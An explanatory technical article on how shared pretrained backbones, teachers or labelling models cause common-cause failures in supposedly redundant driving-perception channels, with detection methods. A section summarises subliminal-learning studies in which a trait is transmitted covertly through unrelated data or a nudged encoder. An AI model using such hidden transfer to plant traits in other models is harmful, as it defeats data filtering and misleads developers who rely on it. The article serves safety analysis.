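# Shared pretrained backbones as a common cause of failure in redundant perception channels

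## What does redundancy promise, and how can a shared backbone break the promise?

In engineering, redundancy means giving a machine more than one way to do a critical job, so that one can take over when another fails. Some aircraft carry three copies of parts of their control systems for this reason. Automated cars apply the same idea to perception, the step that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A channel is one complete path from sensor data to a perception output, such as a list of detected objects. In a car with two channels, the second can catch what the first misses.

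A car might have two pedestrian detectors. Channel A receives images from one front camera and draws a box around each person. Channel B receives images from another camera and marks the pixels that belong to people. Different teams built the two channels and trained them on different images. The car brakes when either channel reports someone in its path, so it fails to brake only if both channels miss the same person.

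If two channels each miss the pedestrian in 1 scene out of 1,000, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it in the same scene is 1/1,000 times 1/1,000, or one in a million. In their NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave this product as the ideal behind redundancy in both hardware and software.

Multiplying the channels' failure rates also greatly reduces the testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind a BMW system that lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams. In its simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, detect one. Over 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians.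 From those counts, and assuming the sensors fail independently, the combined system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Supporting the same figure by testing only the system as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as much data. Werling and colleagues presented this as a first analysis and assumed independence because the three sensors work on different physical principles. The hundredfold reduction in testing depends entirely on that assumption.

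Redundancy works well when the channels make different mistakes. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) equipped a Volkswagen ID.3 with a camera model and a lidar model, then put a box with a car poster on it in the car's way. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, the lidar model found no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. This comparison cannot flag a mistake that both channels make. Nagao and Machida (2026) pointed out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that a better voting rule cannot help either, because a set of detectors can never be more reliable than the share of cases that at least one of them gets right.

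### One cause, two failures

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause. In a cascading failure, by contrast, one element fails and causes the next to fail. The standard also singles out the case in which elements fail in the same manner. Its example is a pair of temperature sensors in a system that shuts down safely when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong by similar amounts, the difference stays small and the system keeps running on bad readings.

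The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition for nuclear plants adds that a specific event triggers a systematic fault, which may have been there all along. For the two pedestrian detectors, the fault could be a gap in what both networks learned, and the trigger could be the first time a person lies in the car's path in an unusual posture.

The standard defence against common-cause failures is diversity. Electropedia's *diverse redundancy* (2015), an entry in an international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines it as the use of different designs or resources for redundant functions, to make such failures less likely. So differences between two channels matter for safety only if they make the channels less likely to fail on the same input.

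### What the two detectors have in common

Channels A and B are both neural networks, each with two parts. The backbone, or encoder, is the large part that turns an image into features, which are numbers that represent things like edges, textures and shapes. The head is the small part that turns those features into the output for one task, which is boxes for A and marked pixels for B.

Training a backbone from scratch takes many images, so developers often start from one that has already been trained on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. This earlier training is called pretraining. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) described starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet as a long-standing habit in computer vision. The paper uses the term "foundation model" for any model that has learned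 from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks.

Developers can then adapt the pretrained backbone in two ways. In full fine-tuning, they continue training on the target task and let every layer change. With a frozen backbone, they keep the pretrained weights fixed and train only a head. Suppose team A fine-tunes fully and team B freezes its backbone, but both start from the same downloaded weights. The finished car has two separate networks on two computers (unlike a shared trunk, where one backbone runs once per image and feeds several heads). If one network crashes, the other keeps running, but a flaw in the downloaded weights can affect both channels because both started with it. Bommasani and colleagues warned that all adapted models inherit the flaws of the model beneath them. Fine-tuning may remove some of those flaws, but how many has to be measured.

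### Measuring how often channels fail together

The joint-failure ratio compares how often two channels fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent:

R = P(A and B fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

R is 1 when joint failures are as frequent as independence predicts, and 0 when the channels never fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel et al., 2022) introduced the same quantity to study people whom every decision-maker's algorithm fails, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. The paper divides by the expected rate because inaccurate systems fail together fairly often by chance, and a raw count would not distinguish this from a real tendency to fail the same people.

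Two channels cannot both fail more often than one of them does, so if each fails at rate p, R can be at most 1/p. For detectors that miss 1 scene in 1,000, the maximum is 1,000. The independence figure can therefore be off by a larger factor when the channels are more accurate.

### Why separate teams are not enough

Eckhardt and Lee showed why R is usually not close to 1, even when the two teams never talk to each other. They were writing about programs, but the argument carries over, and *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies a later version of it to neural networks.

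Imagine all the channels that a given way of working could have produced. For each scene x, let θ(x) be the fraction of them that would fail on it. This is the scene's difficulty. Now draw two channels at random from that population. On one fixed scene their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x) squared. A car on the road meets a mixture of scenes, though, and the average has to run over all of them:

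P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

Here p is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a single channel, and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across scenes. The second step only uses the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Dividing by p² gives

R = 1 + Var(θ)/p²

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only when all scenes that occur are equally difficult. Otherwise R is above 1, because A missing a pedestrian suggests that the scene was hard, and B tends to miss pedestrians in hard scenes too.

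Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent, so R is 1.04, a negligible increase.

It matters a great deal for pedestrian detectors. Suppose that 1% of scenes are hard (darkness, glare, a person half behind a van), and that each channel misses the pedestrian in 10% of those and in none of the others. Out of a million scenes, 10,000 are hard and each channel misses 1,000 of them, which is 1 in 1,000 overall. Both channels miss in 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the hard scenes, which is 100 scenes, or 1 in 10,000 overall. If their misses were independent across all scenes, both would miss in only 1 in a million, so R is 100.

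The 10% miss rate does not affect this result. If all failures fall in a fraction h of scenes, and those scenes are equally difficult, R is 1/h whatever the miss rate there. Better training that halves each channel's misses on the hard scenes cuts joint failures to a quarter, which is a worthwhile gain, but R stays at 100 and the independence calculation is still wrong by the same factor. Eckhardt and Lee made the general point that rare failures are not necessarily independent. If most inputs cause no version to fail and a small portion cause a few to fail, the failures cannot be independent, and any good detector fits this description. In one of their invented examples, getting the failure rate below one in a billion by majority vote would take five programs if failures were independent, but seventeen with coincident errors.

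Experiments with software mostly support the theory. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Knight and Leveson's classic experiment contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently, but that later researchers drastically reduced coincident failures with better training and more stable specifications. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of 48 versions of a program, all written by AI agents. Across a million inputs, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

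The model describes the average over all pairs that the process might produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. The model is also hard to put numbers into because nobody can observe θ(x) directly. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, called it essentially conceptual for that reason. They also restated Littlewood and Miller's more optimistic extension of the model, which covers channels that come from different methods. In the extension, each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. If the scenes that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and R drops below 1.

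### The backbone as a common parent

Difficulty therefore depends on how developers build the channels as well as on the scene. Darkness is hard for nearly any camera system, but a person in a wheelchair might be hard only for channels whose backbone was pretrained on too few examples of wheelchairs. When both channels use that backbone, the scenes it handles poorly become hard for both, and the variance of difficulty increases.

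The table continues the invented example, with counts per million scenes. In the third row, a blind spot in the shared backbone causes both channels to miss the same 500 scenes. Each channel's other 500 misses fall among the remaining hard scenes, where one channel's misses are unrelated to the other's.

| Pattern of misses | A misses | B misses | Both miss | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, all scenes equally difficult | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
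| Unrelated, but only in the 1% of hard scenes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Half from a shared blind spot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 526 | 526 |
| Identical | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A third channel from the same backbone would not help in the 500 blind-spot scenes. Extra channels can even hurt under majority voting. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs where more than half of the possible versions fail.

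Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) explain in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how such a blind spot can arise. If a rare group makes up a fraction q of the population, a random sample of n examples contains none of its members with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Every model trained on a sample without the group may fail on the whole group, even if the model's overall accuracy is high. Retraining on the same sample with different random seeds adds no information about the group. Their argument concerns a shared training sample, but the same reasoning may apply to a shared backbone. If neither the pretraining images nor the fine-tuning images show the group, repeating the fine-tuning adds no information about it.

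A causal diagram, with arrows running from cause to effect, shows the structure:

```
                     scene
                    /     \
                   v       v
team A's data → A misses  B misses ← team B's data
                   ^       ^
                    \     /
                shared backbone
```

The scene and the backbone are each a common parent of the two failures. Werling and colleagues use diagrams of this kind and suggest adding nodes for common causes. In their example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. An analyst who treats these effects as unrelated can underestimate the risk of a collision.

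A shared backbone is easier to overlook than rain because nearly everything a reviewer would look at differs between the channels, including the teams, the tasks and the fine-tuning images. Those differences may well prevent some joint failures, but in the diagram they belong to the outer arrows and do not remove the lower parent, the shared backbone. Kirchner et al. (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, liken independent encoder branches to the freedom from common-cause failures that ISO 26262 requires of redundant subsystems. However, branches that are separate in an architecture drawing can still start from the same weights. Aslam and colleagues call their camera and lidar models heterogeneous and cite the open-source implementations behind them, but they do not say where the weights came from, so a reader cannot tell whether the two had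 anything in common.

Ordinary test reports can't distinguish the rows of the table, because each channel misses 1,000 scenes in every row. Telling them apart requires a test that runs both channels on the same scenes and counts the joint misses. Neither team has much reason to ask for that test unless somebody has compared the two channels' lineage, the record of which earlier models their weights or training targets came from.

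## How does one upstream model reach channels that look separate?

The two pedestrian detectors in the example started from the same downloaded file. This kind of shared lineage is the easiest to discover, because comparing two download records is enough to find it. It is harder to discover when a car maker buys a channel from a supplier, who may have bought the encoder from someone else. An upstream model can also influence a channel that contains none of its weights.

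### Copying the weights

A checkpoint is a saved file of a network's weights. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint starts with the features stored in it, and one checkpoint can serve channels with different outputs. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *UniReFP* that the backbone usually holds most of a vision network's parameters and most of what it has learned. A developer can therefore turn an image classifier into a detector by replacing the comparatively small head and fine-tuning lightly. Geng and colleagues study this as a way to disguise a stolen model, but the steps are the same when the reuse is legal. Channel A's boxes and channel B's marked pixels could both come from networks adapted from one classifier.

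In driving, several well-known pretrained models could be the upstream model. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) names DINOv2, which produces general image features; SAM, which outlines objects; CLIP, which matches images to text; and Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in words. Both authors work at the robotaxi company Zoox, but their survey covers published research and is not evidence of what Zoox's cars run. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives ResNet-152, an older image network, plus an organisation's own data as an example of a minimal AI supply chain.

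A supplier can also freeze the encoder, train a head on top and sell the two as a finished module. Buyers of different products with the same frozen encoder then get the same unaltered features. In an example from outside driving, the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1 uses the language model from Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images, as its text encoder. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, replaced only this encoder with a copy they had nudged towards cats. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of cat pictures rose by 8.9 percentage points.

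A buyer could not tell whose encoder is inside a module from a datasheet that lists its camera, interface and detection rates. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI supply chains often have little documentation of what is upstream.

### Copying the outputs

Large models are often too slow for a car's computer, so developers use distillation: they train a small student network to imitate a large teacher. Sathyam and Li describe a common version in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives class i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training minimises

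loss = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The loss is zero only when the student and teacher agree on every class, including where the teacher is wrong. If the teacher gives a person lying in the road a 10% chance of being a pedestrian, this loss pulls the student towards 10% as well. Developers usually add a second loss based on true labels, which can correct such errors on labelled images. On unlabelled images, the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Two students of one teacher can therefore learn the same mistakes even if they differ in size and architecture.

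In a related method, a large model labels the training images, and the new network is trained as if those labels were correct. If two suppliers use the same model to label their own, entirely different recordings, both inherit its omissions. If that model also labelled the test images, any pedestrian it missed is absent from the reference labels. Both channels can then miss the same pedestrian without the test counting an error, so the measured joint-failure ratio is too low.

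Developers can even use a camera model to train a lidar network. They know the positions of the two sensors, so they can work out which image pixel corresponds to each lidar point. They then train the lidar network to produce, at each point, the features that the camera network produces at the matching pixel. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of features, which Sathyam and Li give as the usual form of feature-based distillation.

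The finished lidar network doesn't need daylight, so it keeps much of the benefit of a different sensor. But it may inherit the camera model's patterns of similarity between objects. If the camera model barely separated wheelchairs from street furniture, learning from it would not have taught the lidar network to distinguish them. The different physical principles that Werling and colleagues relied on in the BMW example apply to the sensors, not to what the networks behind them learned.

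| Route | Upstream weights in the product? | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | Yes, changed by fine-tuning | Name and version of the starting checkpoint |
| Frozen encoder in a module | Yes, unchanged | List of models inside the module |
| Common teacher | Not necessarily | Training record that names the teacher |
| Common labelling model | Not necessarily | Account of how each dataset got its labels |
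| Camera model trains lidar network | Not necessarily | Source of the lidar network's training targets |

A complete inventory of the finished product could reveal a shared checkpoint or encoder but easily miss a shared teacher model, because the teacher doesn't ship with the car.

### Subliminal learning

Choosing the training data carefully, for instance by removing every image on which the teacher makes a known mistake, may not be enough to make distillation safe. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They reported that a second model, trained only on the numbers, came to prefer owls too. They called the effect subliminal learning, and in their experiments it required both models to share the same base model.

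Their experiment with images of handwritten digits is closer to perception. The teacher is a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. It learns to classify digits in the normal way, with no training on the extra outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels.

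The student can then classify digits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives the original accuracy as over 50%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and got an average of 55%, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

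The shared initial weights were essential. In a similar set-up, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, measured 75.16% accuracy with shared initial weights and 9.52% without. When they froze the student's backbone and let only the extra outputs' weights change, accuracy stayed at 8.37%, the same as with no distillation, so the knowledge had travelled through the backbone.

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains this for a single small training step. In outline, suppose both networks start from the same weights, and the teacher's training changes its weights by d, a small step in the direction that lowers its own loss fastest. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the imitated outputs for a small change in the weights. On whatever inputs the student trains on, the two networks' outputs then differ by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference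 changes the student's weights by

Δ = η JᵀJd

where η is a positive step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

d · Δ = η ‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's small step cannot point away from the teacher's. To a first approximation, that step also lowers the teacher's loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any inputs, which is why training on noise works. The student and teacher must start from the same weights, because otherwise the gap between their outputs is not Jd and the inner product of their steps is no longer a squared length.

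The theorem does not guarantee that the alignment lasts over the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora found that it did last, but weakly. About 78% of the student's steps pointed at least slightly towards better digit classification, though on average the steps were nearly at right angles to that direction. When the researchers removed the small helpful component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

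*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that in language models a shared start helps a lot but is not strictly necessary. With identical models from the Pythia family, 97% of runs beat every control run, and the median gain in the trait among those was 35.3 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different order of training data, 19% of runs beat every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points. The gap was smaller in another family, OLMo, at 9.6 against 2.5 points.

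Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues observed it under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so the disagreement may be due to differences in models and settings.

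The cat experiment with Qwen shows that the effect can extend to vision. Amjith and colleagues trained 56 student models only on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal, colour, pattern, art style or object. In 53 of the students, the internal representation of unrelated images shifted towards the teacher's preference. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between images with the preferred animal or colour and images without it.

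None of these experiments tested whether a detector's blind spot can pass from teacher to student this way, and the teacher's ordinary mistakes on road images are probably the larger worry. But the effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model, as they do when both use one public checkpoint. In that case, filtering the training images is only weak evidence that the student is free of the teacher's flaws.

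### How concentrated is reuse?

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford used the word "homogenization" for the spread of a few models and methods across many applications. They saw a benefit in it, since one improvement to a base model can help everything built on it, but they warned that its flaws can be inherited too.

If two teams choose backbones separately, the chance that their channels share one is the sum of the squares of each backbone's share of all projects. Suppose half of all teams use one backbone and the other half are spread evenly over ten more. The chance of a match is then 0.5² + 10 × 0.05², or 27.5%, even with eleven backbones to choose from.

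Public data on model reuse come mostly from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and don't directly measure reuse in perception channels. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and found that fine-tuned models form sprawling family trees of widely varying size. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations removed from the original. Two downloaded models with different names and publishers can therefore share a grandparent, which a check of only their immediate parents will miss.

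These figures cover all kinds of models, and a downloaded model may be used in a student project rather than a car, so they don't show each model's share of use in driving perception. Hopkins and colleagues do report that a handful of well-resourced organisations dominate the creation of the most advanced models. This makes separate channels more likely to share a backbone when their developers want the best one available.

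### Tracing lineage through records

The usual record of a model is its model card, a short document in which the publisher describes the model's purpose, training and limits. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reported that most public models lacked proper documentation and that some cards were empty. Laufer and colleagues found that cards get shorter as models descend from one another, and use more templates and automatically generated text. Licences also change along the way, often from restrictive commercial terms to permissive ones. The card of a model several generations removed from the original is therefore a poor guide to that original.

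An AI bill of materials is more systematic. It extends the software bill of materials, a machine-readable parts list for a program, to models and datasets. For a fine-tuned network, it can give the parent's name, version and cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. If two suppliers list the same hash for their starting checkpoints, the checkpoints are almost certainly identical. Hashes of the finished networks can't show a shared parent, because any fine-tuning changes them completely. A bill of materials that lists only what is in the product also leaves out teachers and labelling models, unless the format has a place for them and the supplier knows which ones were used. The supplier may not know because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, the outputs of one AI system increasingly serve as training data for another, and they carry no reliable mark of the model that produced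 them.

### Testing the networks themselves

When records are missing, statistical tests can sometimes show whether two networks descend from the same model. One of the most rigorous uses the fact that a network's hidden units can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing its outputs. Similar units therefore share positions only by chance in networks that started from separate random weights, but they usually share positions in two descendants of one network. The test, from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), pairs each unit in one network with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether their positions agree.

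This gives an exact p-value, so the user can set the false-alarm rate. For example, a threshold of 1% flags 1% of unrelated pairs. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 language models, the test identified all 69 related pairs. These included pairs in which both models were fine-tuned from a common ancestor, which is the relationship that matters for two channels. The exact test requires both networks to have the same architecture, and anyone can defeat it by shuffling the units after training. A second version works despite shuffling and across different architectures, and can identify individual shared layers, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee.

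*Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024) introduced the task of picking a vision network's parent from a set of candidates. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on families of ResNet-18, a small image network, including cases with repeated fine-tuning or pruning. Its own method detected 99 to 100% of true relationships and wrongly flagged 0 to 3% of unrelated pairs. Yu and Wang's method detected 76 to 99% and wrongly flagged 2 to 12%. Two older methods, which compare networks near the boundaries between classes, detected at most 20%, hardly more than their false alarm rate.

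Shang and colleagues' results depend on having the weights of both networks, the parent's initial weights and sample images from the parent's side. Their method must also first be trained on known families, and they tested it on pairs from the same collection as the training pairs. Similarity scores peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parent and child but only 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, so distant ancestry is harder to establish.

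A supplier who quotes only the accuracy of a lineage test gives little evidence that the test can identify related models. Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, pretrained 10 networks, fine-tuned them into 240 more and tried to reconstruct the family trees with the method from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*. The F1 score, which combines missed and false links, was 0.82 when the descendants differed only in how long they had trained, but zero when they differed in the training algorithm. Accuracy in the second case was still 98.6%, because nearly all possible pairs are unrelated and the method got those right.

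A safety reviewer needs to know which networks share a pretrained ancestor, not the whole tree. In the same collection, fine-tuned networks were at an average distance of 325 from their own pretrained ancestor, measured across all weights, while the pretrained networks were about 2,750 apart. Sorting networks into families can therefore be easy even when working out which network descends from which is not.

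All of this requires access to the weights. With a sealed module, the reviewer can only feed in images and look at the outputs. Geng and colleagues' UniReFP does this with slightly altered images, tuned so that only descendants of one particular network respond to them consistently. It works across tasks, which suits a detector paired with a segmentation network. Geng and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated network; guessing would give 0.5. After ordinary fine-tuning, the AUC was 1.0 in seven of nine settings and above 0.8 in the other two.

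After distillation it ranged from 0.26 to 0.998 and was often close to guessing. Zhu and colleagues' test has the same gap by design, since it counts a distilled student with its own random start as independent. The remaining options are coarser or untried on images. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compares the features of vision encoders and identifies a model's general kind or family with an AUC of 0.92, but not its exact parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) needs only a language model's answers to 3,000 prompts, but it misses 10 to 20% of true descendants, and 5 to 10% of the matches it reports are false.

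A positive result from a good test is strong evidence that two channels are related, but a negative result does not rule out shared failures. Zhu and colleagues trained two language models on the same data from different random starts, and their test correctly treated the models as independent. Two vision backbones trained that way would also test as independent, yet if their shared training images included no wheelchairs, both may miss the same wheelchair on the road.

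## What does fine-tuning leave unchanged?

When two teams each fine-tune the same checkpoint on their own images, their copies become different, but both channels still share whatever neither team's training changes. For a simple linear model, this shared part can be derived exactly, but for deep networks it has to be found by experiment, and the results are less clear-cut.

### The linear case

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, set out the argument for a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Let x be a training input, y its correct label (0 or 1) and p the probability that the classifier gives to label 1. One training step on this example changes the weights by

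Δw = η (y − p) x

where η is a small positive step size. Since η(y − p) is a single number, the change always points along x or directly away from it. However many steps follow, the total change is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is the span of the training data. In any direction at right angles to the span, the weights stay exactly as pretraining left them.

Suppose that inputs have three coordinates and the pretrained weights are (1, 1, 2). Both teams' training inputs vary only in the first two coordinates, and the third is always zero. After fine-tuning, channel A has weights (3, 0, 2) and channel B has weights (0, 3, 2). Each channel now uses a different one of the first two coordinates, but both keep the pretrained weight of 2 on the third. If an input shifts by 1 along the third coordinate, both scores change by 2.

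If a score above 2 means "pedestrian", both channels detect the person in the input (1, 1, 0), which each scores at 3. Then something that neither team photographed lowers the third coordinate to −1, so both scores drop to 1 and both channels miss the person. If the teams had started with all weights at zero, the third weight would still be zero and both scores would still be 3. Separate random starts would have left a different third weight in each channel, so the same shift might lower one score and raise the other.

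A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. If two teams each fine-tune a linear classifier on 50,000 such images, their combined data span at most 100,000 directions, so both classifiers keep the pretrained weights in at least 50,528 directions. These directions can cause shared failures only if real road scenes vary along them.

### Why deep networks are different

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to a network with a linear backbone B and a head v, which scores an input x as v · (Bx). Fine-tuning does not change the features of an input that is at right angles to all the training data, but it does change the head. Two channels can therefore have the same features for an unfamiliar input and still give it different scores. But if the pretrained backbone gives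 a wheelchair user and a piece of street furniture identical features, and fine-tuning doesn't change them, no head can give the two different scores.

Fine-tuning a deep network also changes its features for unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, an image network, on photographs of 17 groups of animals and measured how far the features moved. The features moved an average distance of 0.0188 for the kinds of animal in the training data and 0.0167, or 89% as far, for kinds missing from it, such as polar bears when the training images showed only other bears.

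The span argument gives little protection here, as the network's first layer shows. Each filter in that layer covers a patch 7 pixels square in three colours, so it has only 147 weights. The patches in a handful of photographs are enough to span all 147 directions, so training can change the filter's weights in any direction. An unfamiliar object also consists largely of familiar patches, so training that changes the response to those patches changes the response to the object.

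How far the features move depends on the fine-tuning method. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head before fine-tuning the whole network, the features moved about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0011 for familiar animals and 0.0009 for unfamiliar ones. Across ten tests on unfamiliar data, this method also raised average accuracy from 59.3% to 68.9%. A team that wants the best single channel therefore has good reason to use it, but if both teams do, their backbones may stay much closer to the common starting point.

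### Fine-tuned on X-rays and clip art

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned separate copies of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using chest X-rays and three parts of DomainNet, a collection of photographs, clip art and quick drawings of 345 kinds of object. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights. The copies were compared in pairs that shared the same training images, whereas channels from different suppliers usually would not.

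They compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks treat the same images as similar to each other. Let F and G be tables of the two networks' features, with one row per image and each column shifted to an average of zero. Then

CKA = ‖FᵀG‖² / (‖FᵀF‖ ‖GᵀG‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 when the patterns of similarity match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the X-rays, the values by depth in the network were:

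| Networks compared | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned | 0.671 | 0.823 | 0.605 | 0.409 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuned and original pretrained | 0.623 | 0.459 | 0.290 | 0.188 | 0.045 |
| Two from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.042 |

The fine-tuned pair is far more alike than the pair trained from scratch, especially in the early layers. The near-zero values in the last row call for some caution, because other researchers have often measured high CKA between networks with different random initializations. In block 2, the fine-tuned networks resemble each other (0.605) more than they resemble the checkpoint they came from (0.290), so some of their similarity arose during fine-tuning, probably because they learned the same X-rays from the same starting point. Two channels fine-tuned on different images might have less in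 common.

The networks' mistakes differed much less than their features. On the X-rays, each network answered five yes-or-no questions about disease. When at least one of two fine-tuned networks got an image wrong, both did 49% to 94% of the time, depending on the disease. For two networks trained from scratch, the figure was 47% to 91%. The fine-tuned pair's mistakes overlapped more on every disease, but only by 2 to 6 percentage points. Much of the overlap in both pairs probably comes from images that are hard for any network or are mislabeled, since a program extracted the labels from doctors' reports.

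The clip art results are harder to interpret, because the fine-tuned networks were much more accurate than those trained from scratch (74% against 58%). Two fine-tuned networks shared 3,165 mistakes and had 619 and 584 unshared ones. Two networks trained from scratch shared 5,359 and had 787 and 844 unshared. The fine-tuned pair had fewer unshared mistakes, as Neyshabur and colleagues emphasised, but it also made fewer mistakes overall, and a larger share of each network's mistakes were unshared (16% against 13%).

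The counts and accuracies imply a test set of roughly 14,700 images, which gives a joint-failure ratio of about 3.3 for the fine-tuned pair and 2.1 for the pair trained from scratch. At those error rates, the highest possible ratios are about 3.9 and 2.4, respectively, so failures in both pairs were far from independent.

A channel that doesn't share the pretrained backbone can lose its advantage if it is too inaccurate, so a second fine-tuned network can be the better backup despite its higher ratio. On clip art, the first fine-tuned network made 3,784 mistakes. The second got 619 of those images right, while a network trained from scratch got only 521 right because it was much less accurate overall.

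Neyshabur and colleagues also measured the distance between the networks' weights. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart and two trained from scratch were 822 apart. On the X-rays the gap was much smaller, with the fine-tuned pair 200 apart and the pair trained from scratch 255 apart. These distances are a poor guide to behaviour because separately trained networks have their hidden units in different orders, a fact the lineage tests use. The different ordering adds distance without changing what a network computes.

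### Loss basins

Another way to compare two networks is to blend them. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. If w_A and w_B are the weights of two networks with the same architecture, a blend has weights

w(α) = (1 − α) w_A + α w_B

for some α between 0 and 1. The barrier between the networks is the most by which a blend's loss exceeds the weighted average of theirs:

barrier = max over α of [ L(w(α)) − (1 − α) L(w_A) − α L(w_B) ]

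If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected. Researchers then usually treat them as being in the same loss basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low along the straight line between any two points.

Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks but clear barriers between two networks trained from scratch, even when those two began with identical random weights. A common starting point is therefore not enough to prevent a barrier, and pretraining seems to put the network in a basin that fine-tuning does not leave. They also blended networks fine-tuned on different kinds of image, such as photographs and clip art, and found that accuracy increased between the two ends. In that experiment at least, different fine-tuning data did not push the networks into different basins.

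More recent work mostly supports this. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained start the most important factor behind linear connections and says fine-tuning usually stays in the pretrained model's basin. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly networks stay there by copying a network, slightly changing the copy's weights, and training both on the same data in the same order. When the networks started from random weights, changing a single weight was enough to produce a loss barrier between them. Pretrained networks withstood changes orders of magnitude larger.

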